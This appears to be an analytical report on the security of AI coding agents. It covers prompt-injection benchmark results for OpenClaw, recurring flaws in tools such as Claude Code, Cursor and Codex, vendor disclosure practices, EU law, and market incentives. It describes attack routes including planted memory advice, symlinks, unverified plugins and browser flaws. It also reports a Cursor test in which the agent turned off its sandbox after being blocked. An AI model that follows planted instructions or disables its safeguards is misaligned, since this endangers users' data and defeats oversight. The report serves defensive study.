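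Agents can behave differently on the same test, so Ma and colleagues run each test three times. They report the share of tests in which the agent does the targeted harm at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They also score each run's overall safety from 1 (severe failure) to 5 (fully safe).

The main experiment used version 2026.3.12 with 11 models. On average, the agents did the targeted harm at least once in 22.9% of tests using the older techniques and 47.4% of tests using the agent-specific ones. On the agent-specific tests, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 15.2%, and Qwen3.5-35B had the highest, at 77.7%. Safer agents weren't necessarily less useful. GLM-5.1 had the second-lowest rate, at 16.7%, and completed 94.6% of the harmless tasks, more than any other model.

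Ma and colleagues then repeated the agent-specific tests on version 2026.4.11, which was about a month newer, with Qwen3.5-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They report that OpenClaw's releases after March had isolated the agent's workspace more tightly and marked tool output as untrusted.

| Measure | Qwen, 2026.3.12 | Qwen, 2026.4.11 | DeepSeek, 2026.3.12 | DeepSeek, 2026.4.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in at least one of three runs | 77.7% | 77.7% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
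| Harm in at least two | 60.5% | 62.3% | 40.8% | 38.6% |
| Harm in all three | 43.7% | 46.8% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Overall safety score (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.43 |

The average of the first three rows is the share of individual runs that caused the targeted harm. This share fell from 42.3% to 39.8% for DeepSeek and rose from 60.6% to 62.3% for Qwen. Both changes are much smaller than the gap between models. A user of the March version could have cut the rate of harm in at least one run from 77.7% to 15.2% by switching from Qwen to GPT-5.4.

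Changing the model and the software at once is misleading because how much of the drop is attributed to each depends on which is assumed to change first. Moving from Qwen on the March version to DeepSeek on the April version would have lowered the first rate by 21.2 points. If the model changed first, that change would account for 17.2 points and the software update for 4.0. The update made no difference to Qwen on this measure, so if the software changed first, the model change would account for all 21.2 points.

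### How much the differences mean

The 4.0-point improvement for DeepSeek amounts to 29 of the 726 tests. If each version had run on a separate random sample of that size, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to about five points. Both versions ran on the same tests, so the comparison is more precise than that, and the improvement may well be real. Checking this would require the result of each test on each version, which Ma and colleagues don't report.

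Some of the March figures also differ from those in the paper's main results. For the same model, version and tests, Qwen's rate for at least two harmful runs is 62.8% in the main results, not 60.5%, which would turn its 1.8-point rise into a 0.5-point fall. The other three Qwen figures match, so this is more likely a copying error than the result of a new run. DeepSeek's overall safety score is 3.38 in the main results, which would shrink its improvement from 0.20 to 0.05. DeepSeek's 4.0-point fall and Qwen's 3.1-point rise are the same with either set of figures.

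The test was also poorly suited to detecting what the update was meant to improve. In 48.5% of the full set of risk tests, the dangerous text is in a single message from the user, and labelling tool output can't help with that. In another 30.7%, it arrives once, through a tool. Those attacks were the least successful, causing harm at least once in only 13.6% of tests on average across the 11 models. Even if labels had stopped every one of them, the overall rate would have fallen by only about four points, from 34.7% to 30.5%. (The remaining tests spread the danger over several messages or tool results, so labels might stop some of those too.)

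Ma and colleagues ran OpenClaw inside their own container, but they don't state whether they turned on OpenClaw's sandbox. If they left it off, which is the default, improvements to the sandbox could not have affected the results. The developers fixed the sandbox escape in version 2026.3.31, which falls between the two versions tested. The newer version was therefore safer in at least that respect, but an experiment about persuading a model would be unlikely to detect the difference.

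### Does hardening help only careful models?

Ma and colleagues conclude that hardening the software works only if the model already has some awareness of security. This makes sense for labels, since more warnings won't help if the model ignores them, but not for a sandbox with no network connection, which stops data from leaving whatever the model does.

Two models are also too few to support the conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better than Qwen3.5-35B, but it ranked eighth of the 11 on the agent-specific tests, so it is not a good example of a careful model. A better test would repeat the upgrade with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 19.7%. If Ma and colleagues are right, the upgrade should eliminate a larger share of those models' failures than it did of DeepSeek's. Qwen may also have failed to improve simply because it was vulnerable to so many kinds of attack that blocking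 a few did not change the result.

The researchers also tried adding a separate safety model, either Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard, to watch the conversation. On the agent-specific tests, Qwen3Guard lowered the rate of harm in at least one run by 3.3 points for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Qwen, which fits the researchers' conclusion. Llama Guard's reductions of 0.8 and 1.0 points do not. Neither safety model detected more than 18% of the harmful runs, and warnings sometimes came too late to prevent the damage.

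One test suggests how the software around a model could make the agent safer. The agent reads a project file and, at the user's request, saves the file's advice to memory, but that advice includes copying credentials into documents. All 11 agents saved it and later exposed credentials while writing an ordinary guide for a new colleague. A software rule that kept credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the exposure with any of the 11 models.

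Anthropic's browser tests are stronger evidence that software can protect a weak model, since auto mode stopped nearly all attacks even on the easily hijacked Opus 4.8. The tests compared results with a feature on and off, not between two releases, but they suggest that an update can make a large difference if it checks or limits what the agent does. OpenClaw's closest equivalent is its sandbox, which users have to turn on themselves.

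## Do old kinds of flaw return, and how do makers respond?

Updates fix individual flaws, but the same kinds of flaw keep returning, in the same product and in competing ones. Researchers documented four clear cases between mid-2025 and October 2026. One involved repeated mistakes in Claude Code, and the other three each involved a similar mistake in four to six products. Makers fixed most of these flaws within about three months, left several open, and declined some reports because the user had agreed to trust the folder that the attack came from. The mistakes were mostly in the software around the model, although some attacks also needed the model to follow a planted instruction.

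### Project settings that took effect too early

Some of the Claude Code settings that a team can share in a project's folder can start programs or change which server Claude Code contacts. Anyone who can contribute to the project can edit these settings, so Claude Code shouldn't act on them until the user has answered the prompt asking whether to trust the folder.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three failures that the pair reported to Anthropic for the security company Check Point. Their July 2025 report concerned hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in a Claude Code session. A project's hooks ran as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. That prompt said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so a user could reasonably have expected to be asked again. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning.

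The researchers then looked for a way around the new warning. In September they reported that a project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, so its commands ran before the user answered any prompt. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings.

Their October report described a setting that could send the user's API key (the credential for an Anthropic account) to an attacker, again before the user had answered the trust prompt. This flaw could harm more people than the other two because the key could also give access to files that the victim's colleagues had put in a shared workspace. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user accepts the prompt.

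Anthropic also counts three reports of this kind. In its main example, a hook ran before the trust prompt, but in Check Point's test the hook ran just after the user accepted the prompt, so the two companies may be describing different reports. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Anthropic seems at first to have fixed each attack route as researchers found it, and only the last fix blocked a whole class of attacks. But a later flaw let project settings turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled them.

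OpenClaw also had repeated flaws in how it handled connections from the user's own computer. In January 2026 its developers fixed the flaw that let a malicious link take over the agent through the victim's browser. Four weeks later they fixed another that let a website do much the same. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) explains that OpenClaw had relaxed several checks for local connections, although any website open in the user's browser can make such a connection.

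### Approving one file and changing another

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file. Opening the link opens the other file, so a program that checks only the link's name can be wrong about which file it is changing. Programmers have known about this problem for decades.

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, reports the same flaw in all six coding tools the company tested: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity. A malicious project could include a link that looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. If the agent followed the project's instructions to edit the settings file, it would change the sensitive file instead, which could give the attacker lasting access to the computer.

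The tools failed in different ways. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval but showed the name of the link instead of the file it pointed to, so the user approved a change to one file and the agent changed another. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo it, and Augment didn't ask for approval at all.

In several tests, the model's reasoning identified where the link led, but the permission prompt left this out, so a more capable model wouldn't have helped the user. To fix this, the harness should find the real file before it shows the prompt, and warn the user if that file is outside the project.

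Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed their products between 22 May and 5 June. Augment and Cognition, which makes Windsurf, acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when Wiz published its findings. Cognition took 16 weeks to reply. Anthropic declined the report within a day. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

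Tools that Wiz did not test had the same problem. In June, the security company Adversa AI had published an attack of the same kind, called SymJack. Rowe reports in *SymJack* that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, Grok Build CLI and Codex CLI. Together, Wiz and Adversa AI found the weakness in ten products.

A flaw with a similar effect came to light in Claude Code in November. On macOS, before version 2.1.251, code inside the sandbox could redirect one of the agent's edits to a file outside the project (rulestack, 2026, *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox*).

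### Plugins that weren't the version someone had reviewed

Coding agents can install plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that tell the agent where to download each plugin. A plugin's owner, or someone who takes over the owner's account, can change the code after a reviewer has approved it. Marketplaces therefore "pin" a plugin by recording an identifier for the exact version the reviewer saw. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, calls pinning the industry's answer to poisoned marketplaces.

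On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received that version. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, which would run with the user's access while the agent reported a normal installation. A marketplace can't fully fix this, because the agent does the downloading. Constantin describes the fix as one line of code that compares the downloaded version with the pin and stops if they differ.

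AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the victim doesn't have to click anything. However, the attacker needs control of the repository. To reach people who already have the plugin, the attacker also needs the marketplace to approve a new version, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. An attacker could meet both conditions by publishing a useful plugin and waiting. An add-on that AIR built for an earlier test reached more than 26,000 agents.

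Anthropic fixed the flaw in June, and AIR confirmed OpenAI's fix on 12 August. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by the time AIR published. Its subsidiary GitHub replied that its site already blocks the misleading names the attack relies on, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers answered that Copilot also installs plugins from other sites. That seems a good answer, especially as Copilot's documentation includes a promise that later changes to its repository won't affect a pinned plugin, as Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes.

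Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Google directs users to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning and so doesn't have the flaw, but presumably also lacks the protection that pins were meant to provide. Business customers still have access to Gemini CLI, so its retirement does not protect them, and they may be the most valuable targets.

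### Built-in browsers with looser rules

By 2026 many coding assistants had their own browser, which the agent could use to preview a web app or read documentation. On 29 October the company Forever Security reported flaws in five of them, under the name EMBRACE.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* sets out three rules that ordinary browsers follow. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a page stored on the computer can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what appears in the address bar. Each maker had loosened its browser's restrictions to make the browser more useful to the agent, and each product broke one of these rules.

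| Product | What a malicious page could do | Maker's response by 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run commands, after one misleading approval | Fixed on 1 October, without replying to Forever |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever had reported it |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the computer | Declined Forever's report, accepted another company's; no longer open |
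| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the computer | Microsoft declined the report; still open |
| Codex | Read files anywhere on the computer | No reply from OpenAI; still open |

Claude Desktop and VS Code had incomplete checks for keeping a local page within its project folder, and Codex had none.

In the Cursor test, the sandbox at first blocked the attacker's command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack combined an ordinary browser flaw with the tendency of agents to look for a workaround when blocked. It didn't work every time because it depended on the model's behavior.

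Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that Forever's report is also advertising, because the company sells software that monitors agents. He adds that the technical details are well documented. The same caution applies to AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, and to Wiz, which sells a tool that detects the GhostApproval attack.

### Old mistakes and new features

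GhostApproval is the clearest case of an old mistake in a new kind of product. Reading and editing files is basic to any coding tool, and developers had long known how to handle links safely. Plugin4Shell is similar because, although plugins for agents are new, checking that a download matches what was requested is standard practice.

EMBRACE came from a new feature, the built-in browser, which gave a coding tool an address bar that could be faked and local pages that had to be confined. But the rules that failed were old, and browser makers had spent years learning to enforce them. In January 2026, nine months before EMBRACE, Trail of Bits warned in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that browser agents were bringing back kinds of attack that web developers had dealt with decades earlier.

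Claude Code's settings flaws came from an old mistake in new features. The new features, hooks and tool servers, each gave a project another way to run commands. The old mistake was acting on a stranger's files before the user had agreed to it.

This distinction affects what a maker can do before release. The maker can test for old mistakes by going through the flaws that older editors, browsers and package installers have had. With each new feature, someone has to ask which existing protections it weakens.

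The repeated errors suggest that these companies weren't learning much from each other or from older software. Plugin4Shell is good evidence that they made the mistakes independently. Gemini CLI fetched plugins differently from the other three agents but left out the same final check, so the teams can't all have copied one faulty piece of code.

Makers may also be slow to learn from each other's flaws because researchers first report them privately. Wiz reported its findings to each of the six makers in February and March 2026 and published them in July. This gave the makers time to repair their products, but companies that Wiz hadn't tested couldn't learn from the reports for about five months. Fixes can also be delayed after a maker has been told. AIR told all four makers about Plugin4Shell in June, and Microsoft still had no fix in September.

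These studies can't show how common shared mistakes are, because researchers choose attacks they expect to work widely, and a flaw in six famous products attracts more attention than a flaw in one. Wiz, for example, would have had no flaw to report if all six tools had handled links correctly.

### Does trusting a folder make the user responsible?

Anthropic declined Wiz's report, saying the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. The user had agreed to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic and Microsoft also cited the trust prompt when they declined Forever's reports about built-in browsers.

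There is a reasonable argument that an agent's maker should not be responsible for everything that happens in a trusted folder. Developers usually run the code in a project they trust, and if that code is malicious, it can steal their files without any flaw in the agent. No coding tool can make such a project safe to run. If the maker were responsible, any malicious project would count as a vulnerability in the tool.

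Gal Weizman of Forever replies that people have no real choice. Refusing to trust a project "makes it unusable, so everyone just hits 'Trust'", he told Help Net Security. Wiz objects that a user who sees the wrong file name lacks the accurate information that consent requires.

Which argument is better depends on the flaw. Makers have a strong case against the complaint in Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Once a user has trusted a folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep that approval for later sessions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed the report without a fix. The folder's contents can change after the user has trusted it, but the product hasn't misled anyone, and asking in every session would add another prompt for people to accept without reading.

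In GhostApproval, the researchers have the better argument. After the trust prompt, Claude Code showed a second prompt about a specific edit, and that prompt named the wrong file. A user's general trust in a folder is a poor excuse for giving them false information about that edit.

The browser flaws are harder to judge, but the folder checks in Claude Desktop and VS Code count against their makers. Both companies had limited what a local page could read, so they evidently thought the limit was worth having even in a trusted project. A way around it therefore looks like a vulnerability.

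Anthropic's response to flaws that take effect after a user accepts the trust prompt has varied. The hooks flaw was one of these, yet Anthropic improved the warning and published an advisory. One could argue that its later refusals are consistent with this because the clearer warning made users' consent more meaningful.

Some reports that makers declined preceded or coincided with a change to the product. Claude Code now finds the real file behind a link and warns the user before writing to it if it is sensitive. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added this warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and says only that versions from 2.1.173 onwards give the warning. The two accounts could both be true if the early warning didn't cover the case that Wiz tested.

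Anthropic declined Forever's 23 July report on Claude Desktop but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. If both described the same flaw, the outcome depended on who handled the report or how its author presented it.

The label on a closed report is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. Anthropic gave GhostApproval and SharedRoot the same "informative" label. SharedRoot's discoverers estimated that it affected about 500,000 Mac users, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026).

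### Fixing a flaw without telling users

A maker can also fix a flaw without announcing it. In 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan accused Anthropic of doing this with a flaw in the filter that decides which sites Claude Code's sandboxed commands may contact. The filter and the operating system could interpret the same address differently, so the filter might approve a permitted site while the computer connected to an attacker's. A hijacked agent could have used this flaw to send out passwords and other secrets.

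According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan says the flaw lasted about five and a half months, from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, to early April 2026. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate. He objected that the company had neither requested a CVE entry for the flaw nor mentioned it in the release notes.

Anthropic replied that its own security team had found the flaw first. The company had added the fix to its sandbox library's public code on 27 March and released it in Claude Code on 31 March, before Guan reported the flaw on 3 April.

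Given those dates, Anthropic was right to treat the report as a duplicate, and it deserves credit for finding the flaw on its own. But its reply doesn't address Guan's main complaint, that nobody told the users. An update protects users only after they install it. Someone who had relied on the filter since October might also have wanted to check their logs or change their passwords, but would have had no reason to. Anyone who read the library's code, including an attacker, could have learned of the flaw, and the fix was visible there for four days before it reached the product.

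Guan had a similar complaint about an earlier flaw, which made the filter allow all traffic when it was told to block all of it. Anthropic fixed that flaw in November 2025, after 37 days, and it did get a CVE entry. But the entry named the sandbox library rather than Claude Code, so many affected users would not have realized it applied to them.

A security advisory also informs attackers, who can then target people who haven't updated. That risk justifies fixing a flaw quietly and waiting to disclose it until most users have the new version, but it doesn't justify never disclosing it.

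Anthropic's record on disclosing flaws is mixed. It published advisories for all three of Check Point's findings. But its release notes for the Claude Code version that fixed Plugin4Shell list nine changes and don't mention the plugin check, according to Digital Matters, while OpenAI's changelog for Codex does. By 18 September, none of the four makers had published an advisory on Plugin4Shell, and the flaw had no CVE entry.

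### How long fixes take

| Flaw | Product | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings | Claude Code | 36, 19 and 61 days |
| ClawJacked | OpenClaw | Less than 1 day |
| GhostApproval | Amazon Q | 83 days |
| GhostApproval | Antigravity | 85 days |
| GhostApproval | Cursor | 98 days |
| GhostApproval | Windsurf | No fix after 128 days |
| GhostApproval | Augment | No fix after 144 days |
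| Plugin4Shell | Claude Code | At most 15 days |
| Plugin4Shell | Codex | At most 72 days |
| Plugin4Shell | GitHub Copilot | No fix after at least 79 days |
| Plugin4Shell | Gemini CLI | No fix planned |
| EMBRACE | Cursor | 21 days |
| EMBRACE | Codex | No fix after 94 days |

The times for unfixed cases end on the day the researchers published, so some of these products may have been fixed since. AIR gives only the month it told the makers about Plugin4Shell, so those times are limits.

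Researchers commonly give makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Most of the fixes in the table came within that period, and Cursor's fix for GhostApproval came just after it. Cursor later fixed its browser flaw in three weeks, but this is weak evidence that it had become faster, because the two flaws needed different repairs. Anthropic's times show no clear trend either.

Plugin4Shell offers the fairest comparison between makers because all four learned of the same flaw in the same month and the fix was small. Anthropic released its fix within about two weeks and OpenAI within ten, while Microsoft had not released one after eleven. The difficulty of the work can hardly explain these differences.

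Anthropic released the fix three days before Guan reported the flaw, so its response was perfect when measured from his report, but users had been exposed for more than five months.

### What European law now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. Commercial agent products that people install, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, should fall within its scope. OpenClaw's position is less clear, because the Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

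A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The maker must also inform affected users and, if necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

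These duties probably wouldn't have applied to any of the four sets of findings. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. OpenAI could leave a reported browser flaw in Codex unfixed for three months without having to report it to the authorities, if it knew of no real attack. From what is publicly known, Guan's network-filter flaw wouldn't have qualified either, even if Anthropic had found it after the duties began.

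The duty also depends on makers noticing attacks, which may not show up in their logs. A company that doesn't look for exploitation will have less to report.

Still, the Act may limit how far a maker can rely on its own threat model. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for folders the user has trusted. If criminals started exploiting the flaw that Microsoft declined to fix in VS Code, Microsoft would probably have to report it and inform users, whatever it had told Forever.

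The part of the Act that covers Guan's complaint applies only from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, including which product is affected, how severe the flaw is and what users should do. They may delay publication for good reason until users have had a chance to install the update. The Act will also require makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay during a product's support period, which is normally at least five years. Google is unlikely to have to patch Gemini CLI under that rule, because products on the market before the 2027 date are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

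## Does competition make agent products less secure or more?

Competition probably makes agent products more secure in some ways and less secure in others. It rewards protections that let an agent work with fewer interruptions, such as sandboxes and automated review, and discourages those that slow users down. Customers clearly want more autonomous agents, but it is hard to show that a maker took a particular risk because of a rival. Friction, reliability and user demand explain the best-documented cases at least as well. Competition can also reward security, but only if buyers can tell how secure a product is, and most makers publish little that would help them.

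### Why rivalry might weaken security

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Software markets, he wrote, tend to end up with one dominant firm because a product becomes more useful as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it expensive to switch. A firm that releases an insecure product early can therefore beat one that releases a secure product late. Anderson called "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational behavior in many such markets. Platforms also need outside developers, who would rather not have security rules getting in their way.

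Buyers often can't tell which products are insecure, so they can't avoid them. Anderson explained the effect of this using an argument from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer about $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software maker can't charge extra for security that its customers can't detect, so it has little reason to pay for it.

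The last part of the argument is about who suffers when security fails. When customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove them wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks became careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security than the American banks.

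Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a feature a month early adds a 1% chance of a $500 million loss to users, an expected loss of $5 million. The maker would bear a fifth of that, or $1 million. If the maker has no rival, most customers will buy a month later anyway, so releasing early earns it only $500,000 and it waits. If a rival would take those customers, releasing early is worth $2 million and the maker goes ahead, even though the expected harm is greater than its gain. If buyers could see the added risk, they might stay away and change the maker's decision, but in this market they can't see it.

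### How well the argument fits agents

Being early seems to matter less for agent products than it did for operating systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Of these, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and nine let customers choose between models from different companies. Both features make switching easier. Preferences can also shift quickly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that the self-driving company Nuro adopted Claude Code in late 2025 and that by March it was Nuro's most popular coding agent.

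As customers build more around one product, competitors may find it harder to win them. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has turned its whole software development process into a plugin of standard skills for Claude Code, and moving that plugin to another product would take some work.

The choice of products is also narrower than it looks, because nearly all the agents in the index use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two office agents running on the same model can compete on permissions and sandboxes, but neither can do much about how easily that model is fooled.

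The premise that buyers can't see security fits agents much better. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, such as sandboxing and outside testing, and its researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. The makers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about managing their risks. The two indexes used different criteria, so they can't show whether disclosure improved.

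A protection with an empty entry may still exist, since the researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents. But Akerlof's argument depends on what buyers can find out, and an undocumented sandbox does little to help them choose.

The problem is worse than with used cars in one respect, because the makers of agents don't fully know how secure their products are either. Opus 5 looked very hard to hijack in coding tasks until Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, so even an honest maker would have given buyers the wrong impression in July. But people use an agent for months and can drop it after a bad incident, while the buyer of a bad used car is stuck with it.

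Most losses from a hijacked agent fall on its user or on people who never chose it, such as customers whose records it leaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of makers, calls agent security a "shared responsibility" and says the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants. That is true, but it is also a convenient position for makers. Some have gone further and declined to treat attacks from a trusted folder as flaws in their products.

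Still, makers bear more of the risk than the British banks did. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its own work with Claude Code, so the classifier's mistakes can damage Anthropic's systems. The classifier once stopped the agent from issuing commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Moving Cowork to the cloud also shifted some risk to Anthropic, because code that escapes a sandbox there threatens the company's servers before the user's laptop.

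### The pull towards autonomy

Autonomy has commercial value. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, people using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

The 25% figure compares people who adopted auto mode with others, so it doesn't prove that auto mode made anyone more productive. For example, heavy users might ship 12 pull requests a month and light users 8, whichever mode they use. If three-quarters of the people in auto mode were heavy users, but only a fifth of the others were, the two groups would average 11 and 8.8. The auto mode group would then ship 25% more even though the mode had no effect. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how large or useful they are.

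The ninefold increase is easier to attribute to auto mode, because removing most of the prompts must lengthen the time between them. But the increase is in how long the agent keeps going, not in how much useful work it does.

Makers can advertise these figures, even if the figures don't show what customers gain. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped for approval at 10:05, it would have done nothing until morning. Anthropic chose the customers for that article, so they illustrate the demand for agents that work unattended but don't show how common it is.

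Anthropic's engineering post on containment says that a year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. It argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies give up more by not deploying them, until deployment becomes the better choice, "as long as products can be made safe". This argument would apply even to a company with no competitors, because it would still lose the work that agents could have done. A company that has competitors also loses customers to whoever deploys first.

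The same pressure affects the organizations that buy agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, observes that early deployments have put features and immediate value ahead of security. It attributes this to executives who want to show a return on AI spending and to organizations under pressure to innovate. For example, people share their own passwords with agents because that is the quickest way to get the agents working. NIST describes pressure on buyers, but that pressure reaches makers as demand for agents that are quick to set up.

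### Did a rival ever change a security decision?

Direct evidence that competition makes agent products less secure would be a launch that a maker brought forward, a default it loosened or a test it cut short because of a competitor. Most of this evidence would be in internal schedules and emails, which makers have little reason to publish. Makers have given other reasons for such decisions in public, or their documentation suggests other reasons.

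| Decision | Stated or likely reason | How rivalry might also matter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code replaced most permission prompts with automated review | Users approved nearly everything, and many bypassed the prompts | Annoyed users could switch products |
| Cowork's agent loop moved outside the virtual machine | Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed | Unreliable products lose customers |
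| Claude Code's sandbox stayed off by default | Many common tools don't work inside it | Developers could choose an agent that runs their tools |
| Chrome's agent launched without a separate list of read-only sites | Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks | A simpler design could launch sooner |

Competition could have contributed to all four decisions, but each can be explained without it. There is good evidence that users wanted auto mode, for example. Before Anthropic released it, Zhou had started building his own version, which sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and referred sensitive actions to a person. Vorwerck reports that Zhou dropped the project when auto mode arrived.

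The timing of some releases suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have been responding to each other. OpenAI released its automated reviewer about a month after Anthropic previewed auto mode. In July, Anthropic extended Cowork to phones and the web two days before OpenAI's large ChatGPT release. But both companies were hearing the same complaints about prompts, and a month is probably too short to design, test and release a reviewer from scratch. Copying a rival's feature also wouldn't necessarily make a product less secure, since Codex kept its default sandbox when it added the reviewer.

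I think the most plausible way competition weakens security is by limiting how much inconvenience a maker can impose. If Claude Code had no competitors, its users would still have found the prompts tiresome, and many would still have bypassed them. But Anthropic could have removed bypass mode, and users would have had to put up with it. In the real market, they could move to OpenClaw, which by default runs commands with neither prompts nor a sandbox. A stricter default can therefore backfire if it drives people to a less secure product.

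A better test would examine many decisions to see whether makers loosened their defaults or shortened their tests more often just after a rival's launch than at other times. Such a pattern would be hard to explain by user demand alone.

### When security helps to sell a product

Some protections make an agent more convenient, and competition should encourage these. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox removed most permission prompts, and the company notes that a tight boundary lets users relax their oversight. A company that wants to sell agents that work overnight needs a way to contain or check them while users are asleep.

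This probably explains why Anthropic stopped charging for auto mode's checks. The classifier uses extra tokens (the units of text that makers bill for) on each action it reviews. Until 7 August 2026, Anthropic charged Claude Code users for these tokens, so automated review cost more than bypass mode, which had almost no protection. Anthropic dropped the charge for its individual and Team plans that day, and planned to do the same for Enterprise customers and people using Claude through other companies' clouds. It thus paid for a safeguard its customers can't evaluate, presumably because the safeguard helps to sell longer unattended runs. A simple version of the lemons argument would predict that a maker cuts such safeguards.

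Protections that only add inconvenience don't have this advantage. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, disables several features that people buy ChatGPT for, and it is off by default.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally in April 2026 is the best evidence that a maker will sometimes give up revenue for safety. Anthropic judged that the model could do too much damage, but expected to release models of similar ability more widely once safeguards had matured and defenders had strengthened critical systems. By July it was selling Fable 5, a later model with extra safeguards against misuse, so the decision delayed sales of such models by a few months at most. A company also loses less revenue by waiting when its rivals have nothing comparable to sell, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have waited if it had had a close competitor.

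### What published tests reward

Published test results can counter the lemons problem by telling buyers something about a product's quality. In theory, one maker that publishes honest results can prompt others to do the same. Suppose that attacks on five products succeed 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, and only the makers know which is which. The maker of the best product publishes its result. Buyers then assume that each of the other four has the group's average rate, about 19%, so the makers with rates of 5% and 10% gain by publishing too. Buyers now expect a rate of 30% from the remaining two, so the maker with a rate of 20% also publishes. Only the maker of the worst product doesn't publish, and buyers can infer that its product is the worst.

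Something like the first step has happened. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was publishing more injection results than OpenAI or Google, and it later published the Trajectory Labs comparison, in which Claude Code did better than Codex. A comparison like this gives a rival a reason to improve and the winner a reason to stay ahead.

The chain reaction is far from complete, though. It works only if buyers notice when a maker publishes no results, understand what that implies, and can compare the results that other makers publish. That comparison is hard because makers use different tests, and even two sound tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, as happened with the three versions of GPT-5.6.

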